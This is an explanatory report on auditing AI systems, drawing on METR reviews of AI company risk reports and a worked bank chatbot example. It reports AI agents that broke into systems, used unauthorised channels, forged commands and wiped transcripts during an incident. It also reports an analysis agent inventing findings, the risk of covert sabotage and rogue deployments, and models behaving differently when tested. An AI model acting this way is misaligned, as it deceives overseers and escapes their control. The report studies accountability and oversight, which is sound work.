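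About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model to test explanations for its behaviour.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. One of these analysis agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators eventually caught both errors but expect others remain. They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Using another developer's model might have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to let highly sensitive transcripts out of its control.

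OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with METR. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The findings are good evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but they do not establish whether similar incidents had happened before or whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

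### Anthropic's risk reports

The Hugging Face investigators worked mainly from raw records. METR reviews Anthropic's finished risk reports, in which the company argues that certain dangers from its models are low, and assesses whether the evidence supports that argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 takes harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received the full text of Anthropic's report, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of an internal Anthropic review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible.

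METR rated the reasoning behind 15 claims and found significant problems in seven, meaning problems that made a claim meaningfully less certain without overturning the report's main conclusion. It also rated the adequacy of the information behind 14 of the claims and found it sufficient in every case. Checking that the right sections were present would not have found the problems with the reasoning.

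Two of the private answers show why an auditor should ask how a company produced its results. Anthropic had scanned its simulated training tasks for any that rewarded the model for seeking power, but it told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic review of the unscanned tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, which largely reassured METR.

The other answer concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic disclosed that its experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at this than the published score suggested. The correction made the model look slightly safer, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

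The report relied mainly on a small staff survey to show the limits of what the model could do on its own. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used a staff survey, to support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that matters in a small survey.

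METR agreed with the February report's conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. The updated edition of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the company's document did not adequately support its conclusion.

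METR was likewise more confident in its sabotage verdict because customers had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it released the model. An auditor judging whether a release decision was justified should therefore separate the evidence available at the time of release from evidence that came later. In the bank's case, three months without an incident after a release would not show that the committee had good grounds for approving it.

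METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and had very different access for each. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only the report can look for gaps in its argument, but they cannot recalculate a score or find a failed test that the writers left out.

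Anthropic gave METR the private report and extensive internal data for its review of the part on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report also differed in tone. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's work, that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was a defensible summary of the private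 estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

A company can share evidence with its auditors while withholding most of it from everyone else. Alongside its review of the August report, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and time with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself and did not receive access to them.

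One of the most useful records was the date on which each model became available to most employees, which METR could use to place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Informal staff polls were much less useful. Employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The team's judgement therefore depended partly on other evidence.

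Readers cannot examine much of that evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures show readers where the gaps are, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by its account, often had several plausible interpretations.

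METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) made the gaps harder for readers to locate. For this pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information on how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

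The report opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important and acknowledges that this was subjective, so some supporting details were removed without being marked.

Each company could also leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company started and then withdrew. The four that stayed had no right to approve the final report, and METR regards this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR still avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

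| Review | Company's power over the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently | Only the redactions it considered highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation | Redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms | Whether important information was missing, and which quotations it had paraphrased |
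| Misalignment section of the August report | Veto publication or redact any part | That Anthropic had made no redactions |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic | Redact non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, with a table of what was affected |

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, calls the Frontier Risk Report more rigorous than any earlier independent study of catastrophic AI risk. The Frontier Risk Report cautions that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Both descriptions may be accurate, because an assessment can be the most rigorous so far and still leave the companies with much control. Someone who read only the *Progress Report* might expect more than the pilot could deliver.

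The dispute over redactions intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would see roughly as much as the staff who assess risk inside the company, and they could make their conclusions public. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

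Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports two objections. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks any such right to redact would be fatal to the proposal. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects political and commercial interests to decide what companies redact. Both also fear that auditors who work beside a company's staff will become too friendly with them to criticise the company.

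METR's November assessment partly supports the first objection, since Anthropic withheld most of the strongest evidence. But METR still published a conclusion less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own public wording. On the second objection, METR acknowledges that wanting to keep companies cooperating affected some of its judgements when it drafted and negotiated the Hugging Face report, though it stands by the conclusions.

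### Audits of public bodies and employers

Many government auditors have a legal mandate to examine public bodies, but their methods for auditing AI are still developing. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) reviews the methods available to supreme audit institutions, the bodies that check how governments spend public money. It points out that these institutions' current standards were written without AI in mind.

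The Netherlands Court of Audit has one of the most detailed audit frameworks and has used it to audit AI systems in the Dutch government. The 2024 version covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. General IT controls include who can change a system, so this part leads auditors to access and change logs, which METR's reviews of risk reports rarely mention. Brand and colleagues criticise the framework for leaving out effects on human rights in general and for treating the model and the data as one subject, which groups bias with unrelated technical questions.

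The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published a guide to its AI audits in 2021. The guide treats an organisation's own documentation as a key source but gives little detail on how an auditor should examine an AI system. Auditors who follow it closely could check that the documents are complete without checking whether they are true.

New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The criterion is narrow, which makes the audits easier to compare. An auditor could meet it without looking at prompt histories, approvals or incident records, so a favourable result would be weak evidence of how well the employer controls later changes to the tool.

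Public bodies that buy AI systems have the same difficulty as the bank, because the supplier holds many of the records. Brand and colleagues list the points to settle when buying a system, including adequate technical documentation, access to the supplier's data sets and monitoring after the system goes live. If a government department leaves these out of the contract, its auditor may be unable to see how the supplier trained or tested the model, even with a legal right to everything the department holds.

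### Scores for public documentation

Most large surveys of AI documentation examine material published online, because outsiders cannot sample private records. Erfan and colleagues scored the public pages of nearly 98,000 models, and Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports. Both found large gaps. These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from internal records in several ways, as the METR reviews show.

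A company may keep much better records than it publishes. OpenAI had more than a thousand long transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, detailed enough for outsiders to reconstruct how the agents organised themselves. A survey of public documents would have missed these transcripts before METR described them.

A company can also disclose something inaccurately. Anthropic's February report described its staff survey, so it would have earned the point on a checklist that covered only whether it gave its evidence, despite the miscounted answer. Conversely, a company that reports that a scan failed on 4% of its training tasks may look worse than one that never counted its failures.

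Some audits begin with public documentation. According to Brand and colleagues, the European Data Protection Board's audit guidelines use model cards as the source of information about a system's data, testing and risks. Erfan and colleagues found that public cards often leave most fields blank, so an auditor should ask for the internal test reports before concluding that the developer did no testing.

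### Gaps that recur

In several of these reviews, the company selected the evidence before the auditor saw it. OpenAI's first batch of transcripts is the clearest example, but Anthropic could also decline individual requests during the study of its research pace. The Hugging Face investigators overcame much of the problem by asking how OpenAI had chosen the data and requesting a broader search. They could ask because they had access to staff, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

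Chiodo goes further and argues that auditors need people more than documents. He told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. The reviews support the need for people, but not the claim that people matter more than documents. Talking to staff helped the investigators understand the transcripts, but they could not have discovered the forged commands without the transcripts. Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, which a visiting team of three could hardly provide.

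Auditors also often receive a statement where they would want a record. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed nothing to contradict this. For the Frontier Risk Report, the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Monitoring works less well if the reasoning only appears to explain what a model is doing. METR had other evidence, including technical details of the models and its own experiments, but training logs and the instructions given to graders would still be stronger evidence than a statement from management.

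Missing links between records cause problems for auditors in every setting. The Hugging Face transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, many public models have no traceable dataset, and only one of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined published a safety report naming the exact version tested. The records may be accurate in each case, but an auditor has to infer how they fit together.

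Test records may also misrepresent how a model treats ordinary users. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko, but they give auditors a reason to compare staff tests with samples of real conversations.

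### Which companies and systems the evidence covers

These reviews are not a representative sample, because the companies in METR's studies chose to take part and a company with poor records has good reason to refuse. The findings may make record-keeping at leading laboratories look better than it is. Companies could also withdraw silently from the Frontier Risk Report, which could strengthen this effect if any left because they disliked how their assessment was going.

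All four reviews of company risk reports that METR's *Updates* page lists for 2026 concern Anthropic. The page includes many criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports and none of its competitors' reports, mainly because Anthropic submitted its reports for review. Comparing companies by the number of criticisms would therefore penalise Anthropic for submitting its reports.

Incident investigations are biased in another way, because they begin after something has gone badly wrong. The forged commands and wiped transcripts came from agents that were trying to cheat, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary chatbot's logs. But staff had preserved and collected far more evidence than a company would normally gather for a single customer's complaint.

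Studies of open-source projects and public model pages cover thousands of cases, but many of these are experiments or hobby projects that no customer depends on. A company like the bank has more reason to keep records than a hobbyist and attracts less outside scrutiny than a leading laboratory, so its auditor cannot use studies of either group to judge what to expect.

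## How missing records limit a risk assessment

The auditor of a company like the bank cannot know in advance which records have survived. When one is missing, the auditor has to work out which conclusions depended on it and how much weaker they are without it.

### The mortgage case with records missing

Suppose the bank had kept every record, including the mortgage customer's conversation. The auditor replays the customer's question 100 times with each of the two prompt templates in use on 14 May and counts the answers that recommend a product without an affordability warning. In this invented example there are 62 with template pt-32, which limited answers to 80 words, and 4 with pt-31, which had no limit. The auditor could then conclude that:

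- version 14 answered the customer using pt-32 at a temperature of 0.7, and left out the warning
- the bank had not tested pt-32 for suitable advice, and had given version 14 to half of all users when the committee had approved it for 10% of web users
- the word limit probably contributed to the bad advice
- the bank's fix after the June red-teaming campaign cut the success rate of one attack from 38 to 2 in 100 new wordings.

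The table removes one record at a time and leaves the others in place.

| Missing record | What the auditor can no longer conclude | What the auditor can still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | That version 14 gave the advice, that the committee had approved the model in use, or that the replays used the right model | The answer was unsuitable, and the bank had not tested pt-32 for suitable advice |
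| Prompt history | That the word limit contributed, or that the bank skipped the relevant test | Version 14 gave an unsuitable answer, and its release went beyond the approved group |
| Generation settings | How often the assistant would have given such an answer that day | pt-32 is worse than pt-31, if this holds at every plausible setting |
| Red-team log | That the fix works against new wordings, or how hard the testers tried | Everything about 14 May; for the fix, only that the bank says it works |
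| Conversation log | What the assistant told the customer, or which template it used | The approvals and tests for version 14, and an estimate of which template the customer received |

If the settings are missing, the auditor can run the replays at several temperatures. Suppose pt-32 leaves out the warning in 70% of answers at 0.2, 62% at 0.7 and 55% at 1.0, while pt-31 never exceeds 9%. The auditor can still say that pt-32 was much worse, but can only give its failure rate as a range, from 55% to 70%.

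The loss of the conversation log has a larger effect. A quarter of users received pt-32 on 14 May, so without other evidence there is a 25% chance that the customer did. If the customer correctly remembers that there was no warning, and similar questions produce the same failure rates as in the replays, the chance rises to

(0.25 × 0.62) / (0.25 × 0.62 + 0.75 × 0.04) ≈ 84%

That might be enough for the bank to compensate the customer, but it would be weak grounds for disciplining the employee who wrote the template.

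When several records are missing, the number of configurations the auditor has to test multiplies. With two possible model versions, two templates and three temperatures, there would be twelve, and their results might differ too much to support any finding about this customer.

### Supported, contradicted and undecidable claims

Zhao sorts claims about AI agents into supported, contradicted and undecidable. An auditor can check a claim only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our assistant is safe" is too vague to check, whatever the logs contain. "A second person approved every prompt template released in May before it went live" could be checkable if the bank named the records.

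A claim that every template was reviewed is false if even one was not. Template pt-33 went live on 15 May with no recorded reviewer. If the approval log for that period is complete, nobody reviewed pt-33 and the claim is false, even if other records are missing. If the bank lost part of the log, the auditor cannot tell whether anyone reviewed the template.

Supporting the claim takes more evidence, and Zhao proves this with an argument about possible histories. Suppose the bank's own log lists five releases, all with approvals. In one possible history, those were the only releases. In another, an engineer also released a sixth template without approval and without logging it. The log is the same in both cases, so the auditor can't establish from the log alone that the claim is true. The auditor needs a record that would have captured any release, such as a deployment log that another team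 keeps and that no release can bypass.

The proof assumes that the other team's log is accurate and that the audited team may omit events but does not invent them. If the audited team might also invent events, the auditor needs still more evidence. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real audits.

### A bound for missing logs

A similar calculation shows how far missing logs weaken a claim about a rate. Suppose the supplier's invoice shows that BankGPT held 400,000 conversations in June, but the bank's log contains only 360,000. Reviewers find unsuitable advice in 360 of those, or 0.1%. If c is the share of conversations in the log, r the rate observed there and u the unknown rate in the rest, then

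true rate = c × r + (1 − c) × u

If 10% of the records are missing and the rate in the remaining 90% is 0.1%, the overall rate depends on u, the rate among the missing records. The log can't be used to narrow u, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the true overall rate is between 0.09% (0.9 × 0.1%) and 10.09% (0.09% + 10%).

| Share of conversations logged | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
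|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 99% | 0.10% | 1.10% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 10.09% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% |

The width of the range equals the share of logs that are missing, however low the observed rate is. To show from its logs alone that the rate was below 0.5%, the bank would need to have kept about 99.6% of them. The lower limit holds whatever the missing conversations contained, because the 360 known bad conversations still count.

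The upper limit is correct only if every missing conversation contained unsuitable advice, which is very unlikely. But the auditor needs evidence before using a lower figure, and the best place to start is finding out why the conversations were lost. If one of ten identical servers failed and the bank had assigned customers to servers at random, the missing conversations should resemble the others, and 0.1% is a fair estimate. If an overloaded server dropped the longest conversations, the missing ones may have come from customers with complicated finances, who are more likely to get unsuitable advice.

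The auditor can also try to recover a random sample of the missing conversations from backups. If a sample of 300 contained no unsuitable advice, the auditor could be 95% confident that the rate among the missing conversations was below 1%. The upper limit for the whole month would then fall from 10.09% to 0.19%.

Financial auditors are similarly cautious about samples. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor who cannot check a sampled item, even by another method, should ordinarily count it as a departure from the control. The standard gives the example of a sample of 60 items and a tolerable departure rate of 5%. Finding no departures is acceptable, but two or more may be too many. So if the bank could not find the approvals for two of 60 sampled changes, the upper bound on the departure rate would be about 10%, and the auditor might be unable to rely on the approval procedure even if the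 other 58 were in order.

The PCAOB's rule is about how far the auditor should rely on a control. It is compatible with Zhao's view that a lost log leaves a case undecidable, because that view is about whether somebody broke a rule. The auditor can therefore count both changes against the procedure but report them as missing evidence, not as breaches.

### The audit risk model

When a company cannot show that its controls work, the auditor has to test the outcome more thoroughly. Financial auditors use a simple model to decide how much more testing to do. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the financial statements are materially wrong, so it does not cover the risk that the company will harm anyone.

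Suppose the bank states that at least 95% of BankGPT's answers are suitable. The model has three components:

- Inherent risk is the chance that the statement would be materially wrong if the bank had no controls.
- Control risk is the chance that the bank's controls would fail to prevent or correct the error.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would miss it.

Multiplying them gives the audit risk:

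audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk, estimates the inherent and control risks, and calculates the highest detection risk that meets the target. With a target of 5%, an inherent risk of 0.8 and a control risk of 0.5, the highest detection risk is 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. An auditor has to test the controls to assess control risk below the maximum. If the bank has lost its approval and monitoring records, the auditor can no longer do this, so control risk rises to 1 and the permitted detection risk halves to 6.25%.

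The extra work can be modest. If 5% of the answers are unsuitable, the chance that a random sample of n answers contains none is 0.95ⁿ. The auditor needs 41 answers to bring this chance below 12.5% and 55 to bring it below 6.25%. Checking 14 more answers can therefore make up for the missing control records, as long as the bank kept its conversations. If the bank lost those as well, the auditor may have no way to reduce detection risk. In the worst case, control and detection risk would both be 1 and the audit risk would be 80%.

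*AS 2315* splits detection risk further into the risk that comparisons of totals and trends would miss an error and the risk that detailed tests would miss it. Evidence from the comparisons can reduce the detailed testing needed. The PCAOB cautions that the model does not include every factor that affects these risks.

The figures are also judgements. Under ISAE 3000, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's assurance standard, considering risks is a matter of professional judgement, not something auditors can measure precisely. Precision is especially difficult for AI because auditors have few past cases from which to estimate a figure such as an inherent risk of 0.8. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing whole AI systems, finds that over 66% of the audits it covers are concepts or proposals. The audits' criteria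 vary considerably, and more than half of the documents do not specify who the auditor should be.

An auditor can at least show how much the answer depends on the estimates. With a control risk of 0.5, the auditor could accept a detection risk of 25% if inherent risk were 0.4, but only 10% if it were 1.

A more serious problem arises if the bank and the auditor use similar tools. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses an error that the bank's controls have also missed. If the bank's monitoring classifier and the auditor's automated judge are related language models that fail to recognise the same kinds of bad advice, the judge might miss nearly everything the classifier missed. Detection risk would then be close to 1, and with the original estimates the audit risk would be about 40% instead of 5%. The auditor should therefore have people read some of the answers, or use a judge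 whose mistakes are known to differ from the classifier's.

### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

The auditor must then report the effect of any gap in the records. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), issued by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, sets out three kinds of modified opinion for financial statements. The choice depends on whether the auditor found an error or could not get enough evidence, and on whether the effects are pervasive. Effects are pervasive if they are not confined to specific parts of the statements, could affect a substantial proportion of them, or are fundamental to readers' understanding.

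The table applies the same scheme to the bank's statement that it followed its release procedure in May. In every case the problem is material, meaning large enough to influence a reader's decisions.

| Problem | Limited effects | Pervasive effects |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is wrong | Qualified: one emergency fix had no approval | Adverse: engineers routinely released templates without approval |
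| Evidence is missing | Qualified: the approval log for one day is missing | Disclaimer: the log for the whole month is missing, and nothing can replace it |

An auditor gives an adverse opinion after concluding that the statement is wrong, and a disclaimer when there was not enough evidence to give an opinion. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the statement with an exception. If the exception is a known error, the auditor writes "except for the effects of" the matter. If evidence is missing, the auditor writes "except for the possible effects of" the matter, because the auditor did not find a fault but could not rule one out.

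A missing record does not always require a modified conclusion, because under the international assurance standard there is no scope limitation if the auditor can get enough evidence another way. For example, a server backup containing pt-32 could replace a missing entry in the template history. The standard lists three sources of scope limitation: circumstances outside the company's control, such as the accidental destruction of records; the nature or timing of the auditor's work; and restrictions that the company or its client imposes.

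Restrictions imposed by management call for a stricter response. IAASA requires the auditor to ask management to remove a restriction that is likely to affect the opinion. If management refuses, the auditor normally informs the board and looks for other evidence. If that evidence is insufficient, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the possible effects are also pervasive, the auditor instead withdraws where possible and otherwise disclaims an opinion. When the bank refuses to hand over a conversation, the auditor is missing the same evidence as if the bank had deleted it on schedule, but also has a reason to doubt the bank's other evidence.

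A company should not be able to hide a known fault by losing other records. If the auditor disclaims an opinion but knows of a material error, IAASA requires the report to describe both. In the mortgage case, the auditor would have to report the missing review of pt-33 even if the conversation logs were too incomplete to support an overall conclusion.

IAASA does not let an auditor disclaim an opinion on the financial statements as a whole and approve one part of them in the same report, but the international assurance standard, ISAE 3000, allows separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, even at different levels of assurance. The ISAE 3000 approach suits AI systems better because the surviving records may be good for one aspect and poor for another. The bank's auditor could give a qualified conclusion on release approvals and disclaim a conclusion on the quality of advice. The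 summary should give both equal prominence, since the bank might otherwise quote only the more favourable one.

### AI Assurance Levels

Missing records also limit how much overall confidence an auditor can offer. Brundage and colleagues express this confidence as four AI Assurance Levels. The table gives the main features of each level, with January 2026 estimates of when it would be possible.

| Level | Main evidence | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could still miss | Estimated readiness |
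|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, company statements, a few interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; concealment | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Samples of logs and training data, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests, and staff followed the release procedure for this deployment | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
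| 3, high | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, detailed accounts of computing use | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with monitoring software or hardware; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

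The estimates for the upper two levels depended on significant investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at those levels to cost several million dollars a year. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

A company that cannot produce test logs or decision records will struggle to get beyond the first level, even if its staff cooperate fully. A review based only on a company's finished risk report would lack even the model access typical of the first level.

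The levels measure confidence in a conclusion, not a company's safety, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels' names can also mislead readers. Brundage and colleagues call the first level "limited assurance", which accountants already use for a defined type of engagement, and they acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

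### Abstraction errors

An auditor can receive every record requested and still reach the wrong conclusion by examining too little of the company. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor treats part of a system or organisation as if it were enough to judge the whole. The finding about that part may be correct, but readers draw a false conclusion from it. The table gives their four types of abstraction error, with examples from the bank.

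| Error | How it arises | Example at the bank | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The auditor examines the most visible system and overlooks riskier ones | The auditor tests the public assistant but not an internal version that can read customers' files | Inventory of all models and products, checked against invoices |
| Configuration drift | The system changes after the test, or the test used a different set-up | The bank tested pt-31 for suitable advice, but a quarter of users received pt-32 | Dated history of templates, settings and filters |
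| Non-compositional safety | Components are safe separately but not together | The affordability calculator produces a warning, and the word limit makes the model leave it out | Tests of the complete assistant |
| Boundary mismatch | Security is strong around the product but weak around the assets behind it | The mobile app is secure, but many employees can copy the fine-tuned weights | Access logs for weights and training servers |

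Configuration drift can make an accurate test result misleading. BankGPT passed 196 of 200 suitability cases with pt-31, but the customer's assistant used pt-32, and nobody had tested that configuration in this way. Second-level audits rule out some kinds of drift because the auditors check that the system they examine is the one in use. Higher levels add continuous monitoring.

An auditor who tests only the model can also overstate the danger, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if the controls around it are strong. In either case, the report should state what has to be true for a finding about one part to apply to the whole company. The bank's auditor might write that the test result holds for other channels only if they use the same template and filters.

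### Complete records of an unsafe system

One objection to this emphasis on records is that a company can document a dangerous decision completely. For template pt-32, the bank recorded the author, reviewer, purpose, tests and exact release time. The template passed all its tests but still led the assistant to leave out affordability warnings. If auditors reward complete files, companies may divert effort from safety to paperwork.

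Complete records are not evidence of safety by themselves, but they make faults easier to find. The record for pt-32 contains no suitability test, so an auditor who read it could have spotted the danger before any customer complained. Without a record of the tests, the auditor could not have told whether they were adequate. Even with good records, somebody still has to judge whether the tests were the right ones.

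Even complete records do not explain why something happened. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail can establish the order of events but not that one event caused another. The bank's trail shows that an engineer widened the release on 9 May, the bank introduced the word limit on 12 May, and the customer got bad advice on 14 May. Either change, both or neither might have contributed to the bad advice.

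Experiments can help separate the possible causes. The replays produced 62 failures in 100 with pt-32 and 4 in 100 with pt-31. If the word limit never prevented a failure that would have occurred without it, it caused about 94% of the failures with pt-32 ((62 − 4) / 62). That is strong evidence about answers of this kind, but the customer's answer could still be among the other 6%. The wider release is a different sort of cause. It would not have changed the answer's wording, but without it this customer might never have reached version 14.

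Responsibility is even harder to establish, and Ojewale and colleagues leave it to organisational judgement. The log may prove that Brandt approved pt-32, but only an interview might reveal whether Brandt realised that shorter answers could leave out warnings.

### Testing in place of records

Another objection, which has some force, is that auditors could test the system and ignore most of the paperwork. Gomez and colleagues consider tests of the model itself the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, and such tests can also show that a document is false. If a supervisor has to decide whether BankGPT may stay online tomorrow, a thorough test of the current assistant is more useful than perfect records from last May.

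Testing is less suited to questions about how a company controls its system. Gomez and colleagues point out that testing a model's behaviour does not protect its weights from theft; that protection depends on access controls and monitoring. Assurance about the model goes out of date fastest, followed by assurance about the surrounding systems. Assurance about governance lasts longest because companies rarely change who may approve or stop a release. A test result may need replacing after the next model update, while a sound finding about the approval procedure could remain useful for several releases. Combining all three kinds of assurance costs more, but problems in one area may show up in another.

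Testing also cannot show how an earlier system behaved unless its records survive. To replay the customer's question, the auditor needs the weights of version 14, the text of pt-32 and the settings in force on 14 May. If the bank had overwritten all three, the auditor could test the current assistant thousands of times and still not know how the old one would have answered. Even with the files, the replays would not show how many other customers received the same advice. The auditor would need the rollout and conversation logs to find that out.
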